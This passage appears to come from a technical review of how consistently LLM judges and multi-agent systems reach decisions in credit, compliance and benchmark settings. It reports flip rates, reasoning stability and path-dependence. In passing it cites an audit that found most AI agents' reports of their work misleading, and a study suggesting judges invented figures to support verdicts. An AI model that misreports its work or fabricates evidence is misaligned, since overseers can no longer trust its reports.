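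*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how judge models check whether documents are current, provides a smaller piece of evidence. It at first reused replies from a pilot wherever the prompts were identical, then corrected this by sending all of those prompts again. The score changed on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Gemma 4, an open-weight model running at temperature zero. These rates are at most about 1%, but the true rate per repeated prompt may be higher, because the 1,152 items include some that the pilot had not covered. The rerun was also not quite exact, because most of the earlier replies came from requests in a different technical format.

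### Judge models that compare two answers

The largest repetition studies concern judge models that rank other models, rather than ones that apply rules or policies or assess applicants. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, the judge compares a candidate model's answer with a fixed reference answer and chooses the better one or declares a tie. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way with 805 prompts. Both leaderboards rank candidates by the share of comparisons they win.

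Ayyagari had ten candidate models answer every prompt once, then sent each comparison of the stored answers to the judges ten times at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate over pairs of 4.94% on Arena-Hard and 5.29% on AlpacaEval 2. Flip rates varied widely among the other judges.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
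| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |

The main judge gave more than one verdict on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and the average flip rate on those was 39.6%. Over ten runs, a nine-to-one split gives a flip rate of 20%, as in the earlier loan example, while seven to three gives 47% and five to five gives 56%. An average near 40% is therefore too high for most of the changes to come from a single stray run. Only 26% of the changing comparisons had one dissenting run, and half were split seven to three or closer.

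The other judges had similar flip rates, between 34% and 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts varied across runs. The number of such comparisons differed between judges. Haiku's verdicts varied on only about 19 of 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons.

These figures may understate the variation. Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from caching (returning a stored reply instead of computing a new one), and any cached replies would make a judge look more stable. If the service cached Haiku's replies more often, that could explain some of the gap between the judges. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and a larger one might have raised or lowered its stability.

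Yagubyan reports a higher average minority share, 13.6%, for two smaller OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1, and the minority share is the proportion of runs on a given pair that differed from the most common verdict. The average corresponds to a flip rate of between 14% and 25% over pairs of runs. The median minority share was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs of answers above 20%. The highest share was 56%, because the judge could also declare a tie and the most common verdict on that pair came up in only 44% of runs.

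At temperature zero the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's hardware and batching, but some of the measured variation may be a consistent bias toward the first answer. The order of the two answers was random in each trial, so the judge did not always receive the same input. A perfectly repeatable judge that always chose the first answer would seem to change its verdict about half the time, and at temperature zero one pair did reach 50%. GPT-4o-mini showed a significant preference for the first answer in the main experiment.

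*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found even more change. It reran Arena-Hard with nothing altered, and 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. It had chosen two models whose published comparison was close to even, and it used one family of judges on a single day. At the other extreme, *To Jev or Not to Jev* found two hosted judges that repeated all 50 of their choices, though it asked each question only twice.

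### Why the rates differ

Part of the spread comes from differences in the number of runs, which affects the share of cases that ever change, just as it affects case unanimity. The 43% for GPT-4o on legal questions comes from 20 runs and the 12.5% for Gemini on Arena-Hard from ten, so the two figures would not be directly comparable even if the tasks were alike.

The closeness of the cases matters more. The highest rates come from studies designed around hard choices: appeals on which judges had split, answers of nearly equal quality, and two models that were almost level. Yagubyan's pairs, for instance, had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Han's cases, and an audit of whether an agent opened every file, contain more decisions with obvious answers. An organisation that tests its system only on clear approvals and refusals will probably measure very little variation, and will learn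 little about how much verdicts vary for applicants near the threshold.

Showing that closeness causes the instability is harder. Yagubyan divides the pairs into easy ones, with an average rate of 2.9%, and hard ones, with 23.6%, but defines "hard" by the rate itself, which guarantees a difference. Ayyagari provides better evidence, though not by design. MT-Bench, a third benchmark, has two-turn conversations, and Ayyagari's judges scored each reply separately without seeing the earlier turn. Many second replies make little sense without it, for example when the user has asked the model to revise its previous answer. The main judge gave varying scores to 17.7% of the second replies and 11.4% of the first, and the other judges were also less consistent on the second replies. Second turns differ from first turns in other ways, but the result suggests that a missing document could make the verdict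 on a loan file less stable, as well as making the file harder to judge.

How often the verdict changes also depends on the form of the answer. Most of these studies count every change equally, so each additional category adds a boundary where a case can flip. Ayyagari counts a move from a win to a tie as a flip, just like a move from a win to a loss. A credit system with a "refer" option may show more changes than one that can only approve or deny, though fewer of them would turn an approval into a refusal. Long written reasoning has more points at which small differences can arise, which fits the contrast between multiple-choice and analytical legal tasks.

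Extracting the verdict can add errors. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, the program could not read a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's replies, mostly because they hit the length limit before giving one. The problem almost disappeared once the service made each reply follow a fixed structure with a verdict field. A study that counted such failures as a separate outcome would have reported much more variation from the same judge.

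The remaining sources of variation are the model and the service that runs it, and the evidence does not separate the two. Ayyagari held the cloud platform constant and still found about a 40-fold difference between the most and least stable judges on Arena-Hard. That suggests the models are responsible, but they may not have received the same caching or hardware. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* accessed its hosted judges through an intermediary that sets the temperature and seed without disclosing them. Similarly, a bank that buys its model as a service can often measure the total variation but can't tell whether the model or the service causes it, and a figure measured on another provider's service may not apply to its own.

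### Steady totals, changing cases

Suppose a bank runs the same 1,000 applications through its system twice and approves 600 each time. Although the approval rate is unchanged, 100 applicants may have got different answers, with 50 going from approval to refusal and 50 from refusal to approval.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, more than a fifth of the individual outcomes changed on a rerun, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Changing the judge moved the overall score by up to four percentage points.

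Large totals are steady because noise in individual verdicts averages out. If runs are independent and every change is between a win and a loss, the variance of one verdict is half its flip rate, and the variance of the average over n verdicts is half the mean flip rate divided by n. With Ayyagari's flip rate of 4.94% and 500 prompts, that gives 0.0247/500, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points in a candidate's win rate. Noise of that size is too small to reverse a ten-point gap between two candidates but could reverse a half-point gap.

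On the main judge's leaderboards, the same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, and no candidate moved from beating the reference model to losing to it. However, two Llama models with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% appeared in the opposite order in four of the ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even Haiku, which was very stable, produced a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts could swap them.

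Even if few verdicts change between runs, the overall decision can change when the total is close to a cut-off. For example, if a contract requires a system to pass 90% of its checks and the system passes about 90%, a few changed verdicts decide whether the supplier has met the terms.

In the audit of agents' reports, too, the total was more stable than the individual verdicts. The researchers drew one of the eight verdicts for each record at random, recalculated the share of misleading reports, and repeated this 5,000 times. The share was between 80.5% and 81.7% in 95% of the draws. The 80.4% they had published from single verdicts falls just outside that range, but the difference is too small to change anyone's view of the agents. The label on any of the 69 disputed records, however, depended on which verdict was drawn. *Behind Aggregate Scores* concludes that a regulatory audit of individual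 items would need a written procedure for repeating the test, because a list of failed items is less stable than an overall score.

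## Can identical verdicts hide different decision processes?

They can. Two runs may refuse the same loan based on different figures, and a system may give an applicant the same verdict on every run only because it gives all applicants that verdict. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured the first problem in judge models that check documents against written instructions. Han measured both problems in simulated financial decisions.

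### Same answer, different evidence

Shergadwala, who works at the business software company Workday, simulated two human resources tasks in which a model turns notes about an employee into a performance review, or a worker's history and goals into a "career vision statement". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters each wrote one document for each of 80 invented employees, 320 in total. The same four models then acted as judges.

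Each judge model answered a list of yes/no questions about every document, such as whether the review had at most 200 words or avoided corporate jargon, and briefly justified each answer. Shergadwala repeated every check 90 times at temperature zero. Average verdict agreement was above 99% for both uses, on both factual and style questions. Ayyagari found that judge models are not always this consistent.

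Justifications are harder to compare than verdicts because two sentences can give the same reason in different words. Shergadwala reduced each justification to a "fingerprint". For questions about length, this was the number the judge reported, so "The text contains 155 words" became "155". For questions about specific content, it was the passage the judge quoted. For most questions about style or format, it was the justification without punctuation and common words. A small language model converted each fingerprint into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program grouped fingerprints with almost the same lists. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group. If a judge reported 155 words in 40 of its 90 runs and scattered other counts in the rest, its reasoning stability would be 40/90, or 44%.

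| Question | Verdict agreement | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 99.57% | 19.38% |
| Does the career statement have at most 500 words? | 99.99% | 29.84% |
| Does the career statement feel "action-oriented"? | 100% | 35.24% |
| Does its headline work as a punchy slogan? | 99.95% | 83.26% |
| Does it name at least two of the listed skills? | 100% | 92.34% |
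| Does the review quote at least two of the listed projects? | 100% | 95.87% |

When checking the 200-word limit, the judges almost always repeated their verdict, but the most common word count appeared in fewer than one run in five on average. Models read tokens rather than words, which makes exact counting difficult. Finding a named skill or project is easier to repeat because the evidence is a specific string in the document, so the judge has little choice about what to quote.

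Miscounting matters more when a document's length is close to the 200-word limit. If a judge counts 145 words in a 150-word review on one run and 160 on the next, both counts are wrong, but the verdict is correct both times because both are under 200. The same errors on a 198-word review would give counts of 193 and 208, and therefore opposite verdicts. The high agreement may mean only that few documents were close to the limit.

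The low scores on style are weaker evidence of changing reasons. Shergadwala made the clustering strict enough to separate 155 from 156 and applied the same threshold to prose, where two paraphrases of one reason could easily fall into different groups. The judges also cited different words, such as "transform" and "lead", in different runs when assessing whether a statement felt action-oriented, but both justifications are sound if the statement contains both words.

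Reasoning stability also depends on the number of runs. On the 200-word question, it was 33% with five runs and 19% with all 90 pooled. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because the score for five runs can't go below 20%, even if every run gives a different count. A supplier who reports reasoning stability from a few runs will tend to overstate it.

Shergadwala also raises the possibility that the judges were defaulting to "yes". One sign is the gap between raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance. On whether the headline used an active verb about the future, agreement was 99.80% but kappa was only 0.523. For example, if 99% of answers are "yes", two answers picked at random match 98.02% of the time, so an observed agreement of 99% gives a kappa of (0.99 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical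 artefact, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure repetition, but it also suggests that the documents gave the judges few occasions to answer "no". Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so the agreement figures cannot distinguish a careful judge from one that approves everything.

### Measures of the trace, the process and the spread of verdicts

Han's experiments use separate measures for these problems. Exact trace agreement is the share of cases in which every run leaves an identical trace, character for character:

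R_T = (1/n) × Σ_c [z_c1 = z_c2 = … = z_cK]

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of runs per case, and z_ck is the trace of run k on case c. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Process agreement replaces identity with a looser match:

R_P = (1/n) × Σ_c [z_cj ≈ z_ck for every pair of runs j and k]

The symbol ≈ means that two traces agree on everything material. Han used a simple proxy for this: two stages match if they contain the same numbers and mention the same permitted actions, in any order and any wording. Under this rule, "Refer, since debts take 40% of income" matches "Debts are 40% of income, so refer". However, the proxy does not capture what a number refers to, its units or any negation, so two stages would still match if one swapped the figures for income and debt or changed "approve" to "do not approve". Conversely, one extra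 number breaks the match even if it has no bearing on the decision.

Verdict differentiation compares the modal verdicts of different cases within each type, such as credit or trading:

D_V = average over case types of H / log L, where H = −Σ_v q_v log q_v

L is the number of permitted verdicts for that type, and q_v is the share of its cases whose modal verdict is v. H, the entropy of those verdicts, measures how evenly they are spread. For eight credit applications with three permitted verdicts, seven approvals and one referral give 0.34, while four approvals and four denials give 0.63.

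### One agent or ten

Han's Study 2 used the same 32 fictional cases and 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the temperature tests and changed only the number of agents handling each case. In the one-agent design, a single call reads the case and decides. In the ten-agent design, three agents read the case and report its facts, the market conditions and the policy rules. Seven more agents use other agents' reports to assess matters such as risk and compliance. A final call, the decider, then returns the verdict without seeing the original case.

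At temperature zero, both designs had perfect outcome reproducibility, returning the same verdict on a given case in every run. But they agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank could move from one agent to ten without changing its model or lending policy, measure perfect reproducibility before and after, and still get different verdicts in half its cases. Han describes the arrangement of agents as a hidden layer of policy. The direction of the change partly reflects the roles Han chose, which included a critic instructed to argue against the emerging consensus, so the result does not show that larger teams are always more cautious.

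Han then reset the temperature to the model's default and ran the ten-agent design ten times per case. The traces differed between runs at every stage in all 32 cases, but the verdict differed in only 25. In the other seven cases, all ten runs reached the same verdict even though their traces differed.

The relation between the two kinds of agreement is simple. Let A_T be the chance that two runs leave identical traces, and κ the chance that two runs with different traces still return the same verdict. Identical traces contain identical verdicts, so the chance that two verdicts match is:

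A_O = A_T + κ(1 − A_T)

For a larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model running ten agents at temperature zero, A_T was 0.45 and κ was 0.84, which gives a verdict agreement of 0.45 + 0.84 × 0.55, or 0.91. At the default temperature, A_T was zero in every design Han tested, so every match between verdicts came from two runs with different traces.

The same process can produce different text, so Han applied the word-and-number proxy. The table shows how many of the 32 cases had all five runs match at the default temperature.

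| Model and rule | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, numbers and actions | 8 | 0 |
| 8 billion parameters, numbers and actions | 3 | 0 |
| 3 billion parameters, actions only | 18 | 1 |
| 8 billion parameters, actions only | 18 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model, did no better on the stricter rule. Its three runs matched in a quarter of the cases with one agent and in none with ten.

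The zeros exaggerate how much the process varies. A case passes only if every stage matches in every run, so adding stages makes the test harder even if each agent is as consistent as before. If each call independently has a 90% chance of matching, a one-call design passes 90% of the time, but an 11-call design passes only 31% of the time (0.9^11). Han acknowledges this but does not say how much of the drop reflects a real change in the process. A case fails if one agent adds a stray figure in one run out of five, even if the decisive facts never change. Reporting agreement stage by stage, or only on the facts that reached the decider, would make designs of different sizes easier to compare.

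The one-agent results do not have this problem because there is only one stage to compare. Three-quarters of those cases still failed on the smaller model, although modal agreement on the verdict was about 0.9. The proxy is too crude to show how many failures involved a different reason for the decision, but it shows that verdict agreement is a poor guide to whether the figures in the record repeat.

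### More agreement, fewer distinctions

Han also increased the number of agents to 50 and ran each case five times at the default temperature. Across the smaller model's 1,120 runs, no two runs of the same case produced the same trace.

| Agents | Modal agreement | Verdict differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.367 |
| 20 | 0.869 | 0.264 |
| 40 | 0.875 | 0.086 |
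| 50 | 0.850 | 0.086 |

The system's reliability, measured by modal agreement, drops at five agents and then largely recovers, but it recovers because the details of each case have less influence on the verdict. The money-laundering alerts were at first split between "clear" and "escalate", but with 40 agents all eight were escalated. Since each type has eight cases and two or three permitted verdicts, a differentiation of 0.086 means that 31 of the 32 cases received the standard verdict for their type.

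Han attributes this to repeated summarising. If a risk agent leaves an applicant's income out of its report, the later agents cannot restore it, because they never see the application. This is plausible, but the larger designs also had more calls and longer contexts, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The measure is also unstable with so few cases. When Han recalculated the 40-agent result for the 8-billion-parameter model from three runs instead of five, differentiation rose from 0.214 to 0.414.

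### Perfect agreement from a system that approves everyone

In Study 4, Han repeated the experiment on 32 real applications for home-equity credit lines, from a dataset released by the credit-scoring company FICO. Each application listed five credit attributes. Han had already fitted a conventional statistical model to the dataset, and it denied 12 of the applicants, referred 10 and approved 10. The language models received the same five attributes and chose among the same three verdicts, five times per application.

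| Design | Modal agreement | Cases with identical traces | Approve / refer / deny | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, one agent, temperature zero | 1.000 | 32 | 32 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 3B model, ten agents, temperature zero | 0.981 | 21 | 2 / 15 / 15 | 0.804 |
| 3B model, one agent, default temperature | 0.863 | 0 | 32 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| 3B model, 50 agents, default temperature | 0.744 | 0 | 0 / 2 / 30 | 0.213 |
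| 8B model, 50 agents, default temperature | 0.831 | 0 | 0 / 30 / 2 | 0.213 |

At temperature zero, the one-agent system gave the same verdicts on every run. Its records were byte-for-byte identical, so its process agreement was also perfect by any sensible standard. It approved all 32 applicants, including the 12 that the earlier credit model had denied. A bank that monitored only reproducibility would have given this system the highest possible score.

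Han proves that repeating one case more often cannot reveal whether identical verdicts hide different decision processes. A system that always finds the correct verdict and one that always approves will each repeat a single verdict on any given application, however many times they run. Any measure that counts repetitions without regard to which verdict repeats therefore gives both systems the same score. Telling them apart requires either a known correct answer or at least two cases that deserve different verdicts.

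The 12 denials came from Han's fitted model, not from a record of who later failed to repay, so they do not prove that 12 of the approvals were mistakes. They do show that the applications differed enough for a simple model using the same five attributes to sort them into three groups. The language model was very small, and a better one might have told the applicants apart. On the fictional cases, Claude Sonnet 5 working alone had a differentiation of 0.749, compared with 0.324 for the small model. Han's point is about the measure, which gave a perfect score to a system that made no distinctions.

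A high differentiation score doesn't show that a system decides well. A system that sorted people by the first letter of their surname could score close to 1 and give the same verdicts on every run. The ten-agent design scored 0.804 but approved only two applicants. The credit model had approved ten, so at least eight of those applicants received a referral or a denial. Of the same 32 applicants, the 50-agent design with the smaller model denied 30, while the one with the larger model referred 30.

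### Different steps to the same verdict

An agent's tool use shows part of its decision process. Khatchadourian recorded agents that investigated faulty financial records and chose to repair the record automatically, escalate it or quarantine it. Claude Sonnet 4 returned the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the 50 cases, but it used the same tools in the same order on only 26%, and the same set of tools, ignoring order and repetition, on 56%. In Khatchadourian's compliance task, the same model used the same set of tools on every case, so its runs differed only in the order or number of look-ups.

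One of the faulty records contained a negative trade price. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called a tool that escalates the problem to a human, a difference that a comparison of verdicts alone would miss. The tool was simulated, but in a working system the first run might have alerted a member of staff while the others left the record in quarantine.

The three matching verdicts may not all be agent decisions. When Khatchadourian's software could not find a permitted decision in an agent's reply, it filled in the last option on the list, which for this task was "quarantine". The logs do not show which verdicts the software supplied. A constant default can therefore come from the surrounding software as well as from the model. A model can also score 100% for repeating its sequence of tools without using any, as Granite 3.3 did across its 400 runs in the compliance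 task.

Some differences in procedure matter more than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or valuing stock, ten times each. Models completed tasks correctly 90.2% of the time when their sequence of tools stayed much the same between runs, and 61.2% of the time when it varied more. Variation in the inputs to the tools had no detectable relation to success, and Yagubyan explains that most of it was trivial, such as "Alice" versus "alice".

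These results apply only partly to governance. Ambiguous tasks may cause both errors and varied procedures, so a varied sequence is a warning sign but not necessarily the cause of the failure. The finding about inputs also applies only to tasks where a slightly different search finds the same thing, which is not always true of a sanctions check.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

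A model's written justification may not describe what determined its verdict. Han and Shergadwala both cite earlier research on unfaithful explanations, which give a plausible reason instead of the actual one. Comparing justifications is therefore an uncertain way to tell whether two runs depended on the same facts, whether the explanations match or differ.

Conventional credit models are a clear example of the first possibility. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Auditability*, trained such models on public lending data and kept each one fixed, so an applicant's score could not change. They explained each score with KernelSHAP, a method that estimates how much each attribute contributed by testing random combinations of attributes. They ran it 30 times per applicant and compared the three most important reasons from each run. With 100 sampled combinations, the average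 overlap between two runs was 0.76 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, using the same measure that Sulpovar and colleagues used for search results.

Two runs could give different sets of reasons more often than the roughly one time in four that Zhou and colleagues infer from the average overlap of 0.76. For example, an average of 0.75 could arise if half of all pairs of runs matched exactly and the other half shared two reasons out of three, which counts as an overlap of 0.5. With 5,000 sampled combinations, the overlap rose to 0.97 and 0.93. TreeSHAP, which calculates the contributions exactly for models built from decision trees, gave the same reasons every time. In this experiment, the applicant's explanation changed while the decision process stayed the same.

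The text a language model writes can also influence its verdict, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judge models contradicted themselves when the two answers they were comparing swapped places. Asking the judges to write their own marking criteria first reduced these contradictions by 16.1%. The criteria evidently affected the verdicts, but this does not show that the justification for any single verdict is complete or accurate.

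The same uncertainty applies to Shergadwala's word counts. Shergadwala argues that the judges made up figures to support a verdict they had already reached. But the instructions listed the justification before the answer, so the judges probably wrote the count first. They may have miscounted and then drawn the correct conclusion from the wrong number. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies.

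A more direct test is to change the fact given as the reason and run the case again. If the stated reason for a refusal is a missed payment, the tester removes it from the file. Han did this with the conventional credit model, and each of three single changes turned a denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. With a language model, the tester needs to run both versions several times, because the verdict might have changed without the edit. If the verdict stays the same, the missed payment may have played no part, or it may have been one of two grounds that were each enough for a refusal.

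### When different reasons matter

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income or who has missed a payment in the past year. An applicant fails both tests. One run cites the debts and another cites the missed payment. Both reasons are true and either one justifies the refusal, so the difference doesn't undermine the verdict. If anything, the refusal is more secure, since it would stand even if one of the facts were wrong.

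Matching verdicts hide an error if one of the reasons is false. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with a similar name, the second run's refusal is correct only by accident, and the same mistake would cause a wrong refusal for someone with low debts. A verdict that changes between runs at least gives a reviewer a reason to look. Shergadwala points out that a steady verdict with invented evidence can pass without human review and leave a record that misleads anyone who later relies on it.

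Even when two reasons are both true, they can affect the applicant differently. Zhou and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain a refusal. Someone who learns only about the missed payment may wait a year, apply again and be refused because of the debts. The bank could avoid this by having the system check every ground for refusal and list all that apply, instead of stopping at the first.

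If the applicant proves on appeal that the payment arrived on time, the bank also needs to know whether the debts alone were enough for refusal in the original decision. Running the system again may produce a refusal based on the debts, but that is a new reason, which the applicant has had no chance to answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes a comparable situation in content moderation, in which a judge model issues a decision and the affected person, or another model acting for them, replies with a counterargument. The paper suggests this as a possible future use but does not test it.

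Reasons also matter for people who have not applied yet. Suppose the next applicant has high debts but has never missed a payment. A system that refused the first applicant because of the debts should refuse this one too, while a system that relied on the missed payment might approve. Two runs can therefore agree on every case in a test while applying different rules, if the test contains no case where those rules give different verdicts. An organisation can look for this by writing new cases in which only one of the reasons from its traces applies.

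Some of the variation is avoidable. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to check anything it can verify, such as a word count, and using judge models only for questions that need interpretation. A loan system could likewise calculate the debt-to-income ratio once, outside the model, so that every run starts from the same figure. The model could still weigh that figure differently from run to run.

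## Does a deterministic process remove path-dependence?

A deterministic process does not remove path-dependence. It can still produce opposite results from two almost identical starting points, as with the earlier risk score that started at 49 or 51. The risk is greatest in systems that reuse their own output as input, such as agents that work in steps and committees of agents that debate, because each round can enlarge a trivial initial difference.

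Suppose a compliance system reviews a document using a strictness score between 0, the most lenient, and 1, the strictest. In each round the score moves away from 0.5 by half its distance from 0.5, and it stops at 0 or 1:

s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.5 × (s(t) − 0.5)

| Round | Start at 0.49 | Start at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.466 | 0.534 |
| 6 | 0.386 | 0.614 |
| 9 | 0.116 | 0.884 |
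| 10 | 0 | 1 |

Every rerun from the same start gives the same result, so the flip rate is zero. But the distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, so moving two starts on either side of 0.5 closer together only briefly delays their divergence. Starts of 0.499 and 0.501 differ by just 0.002, yet they reach opposite ends after 16 rounds.

Other deterministic recursions shrink differences. If the score moved halfway towards 0.5 in each round, the starts of 0.49 and 0.51 would be only 0.00002 apart after ten rounds. But starts of 0.1 and 0.9 would also end less than 0.001 apart, so the system would treat a harmless document and a dangerous one alike. A useful process has to preserve the differences that matter and remove the rest, and a deterministic process may fail to do either.

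Agents have the same structure as this example. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as including the conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. The model turns that state into an output, the software turns the output into an action, and the action's result updates the state. If the random draws and the environment are fixed, this loop is a deterministic recursion whose starting point includes the wording of the original request.

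### Committees that argue for 20 rounds

In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, an earlier version of their committee study, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) measured how far repeated runs drift apart. They ran hosted models at temperature zero on 12 policy scenarios about immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI rules. Five agents each speak once per round for 20 rounds. An agent receives the scenario, the last 15 arguments and a table of everyone's latest preferences. It then writes up to 110 words and divides a total of 1 among the options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After the last round, the agents vote privately and the majority decides.

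The divergence index compares the committees' average preferences in each round:

D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} ‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖

R is the number of runs, usually 20, and p_i(t) is the average preference of the five agents in run i at round t. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, so committees with average preferences (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are 0.14 apart. D(t) is the mean of this distance over all pairs of runs. Shimao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. A slope of λ means D(t) grows by a factor of e^(17λ) over those 17 rounds.

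The table gives the results for a scenario in which the committee chooses a national health insurance system. In some committees each agent had a role, such as chairing the discussion, defending individual rights or assessing security risks. In mixed committees the agents ran on different companies' models.

| Committee | Slope | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
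| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Roles and mixed models each increased the growth, but combining them produced less growth than mixed models alone. The effect of roles also depended on the scenario. In single-model committees, the slope was positive in all 12 scenarios with or without roles, but roles raised it in six and lowered it in six.

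Not all of these slopes show that debate amplifies differences, because a hosted service can add a little numerical noise in every round. If each round only added an independent random shift to each committee, the distance between committees would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fit would give a slope of about 0.05. Accumulated noise could therefore explain three of the four rows, but not the fivefold growth. The estimates are also rough. In an immigration scenario, committees with roles had slopes of 0.084, 0.088 and 0.040 at nearly identical temperatures of 0, 0.00001 and 0.0001.

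In the immigration scenario, the committee with roles departed from its most common final recommendation in nine of 20 runs at temperature zero, so at least 52% of pairs of runs disagreed. The committee without roles made the same recommendation all 20 times. Its members formed a majority in the first round of every run, so there was little left for the debate to change. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made almost no difference to either committee.

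### The chair and the memory of past arguments

Much of the instability in the immigration scenario came from the chair, which was instructed to combine different views and move the group towards consensus. The chair changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while every other role averaged less than once. When Shimao and colleagues removed the chair's instructions but kept the agent, all 20 runs reached the same decision. The slope fell from 0.084 to 0.030 but remained positive, so runs can keep diverging even when they reach the same decision. Removing the chair's instructions also lowered the slope in four other scenarios, although in three of them the difference could be due to chance.

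Feedback also passes through the agents' memory. With five agents, the last 15 arguments cover three full rounds, so a phrase from one round can influence the next three. Cutting the window to three arguments lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one lowered the slope in both scenarios where the researchers tried it. Some divergence remained, which is unsurprising because the agents could still see everyone's latest preferences. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations stayed as good. A committee that forgets most of its discussion may be steadier because it considers less. Han's largest groups of agents similarly became more consistent while losing the details of each case.

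Despite their paper's title, Shimao and colleagues present the slope as an empirical index of instability and do not claim that such committees are chaotic in general. Mathematical chaos involves sustained growth from arbitrarily small differences. These experiments cover 20 rounds, and the average preferences of two committees can differ by at most about 1.4, so the gap between them cannot keep growing.

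### The same facts in different words

Testing whether wording alone can change a recommendation requires removing the random variation between runs of the same text. The earlier version of the committee study tried six phrasings of the immigration scenario, once each, on a hosted service. Four led to one option and two to another. But runs of the unchanged text had varied even more, and their paths had diverged faster, so the split could have come from the service's random variation rather than the wording.

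The later version, *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, solves this problem with the self-hosted committees mentioned earlier, which ran on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. The committees received 20 versions of the text: the original, ten rephrasings and nine changes of formatting. Their paths separated over the rounds, and the recommendation often changed. Because exact reruns were identical, any difference between two runs must have started with the text. This is the clearest demonstration that a fully repeatable governance process can be path-dependent, though a small model may be more easily swayed than the ones an organisation would use.

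Sensitivity to wording doesn't require a loop. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, in 138 scenarios that turned on the ordinary meaning of a term. One turned on whether a navigation system damaged in a car counted as an "accessory". This is a realistic use, since a US federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has put similar questions to language models and discussed the answers in his opinions. Each question had nine versions. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some added a "not", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some offered lettered options.

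Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine forms. Five of those nine came from GPT-4, which was tested on 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result rephrases the question until the model gives the answer they want. An insurer and a policyholder could each do this and get opposite verdicts, even if the model always gave the same answer to the same phrasing.

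The figure of nine in 2,070 makes the models look more erratic than they were. Full agreement across nine forms is a strict test, and GPT-4's answers agreed on at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Several forms were also hard to parse, such as one asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. When the four forms that caused most of the disagreement are excluded, about a third of the combinations were unanimous. Some of the smaller models gave nearly the same answer to every scenario, and a model that answers "no" to everything contradicts itself when the question is negated. None of the 15 was a reasoning model, and current models may do much better.

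### Early forks in single agents

A small early difference can also lead a single agent to take a different route. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software problems. Two runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at the fifth token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. The lower temperature delayed the divergence but did not make success rates steadier between runs.

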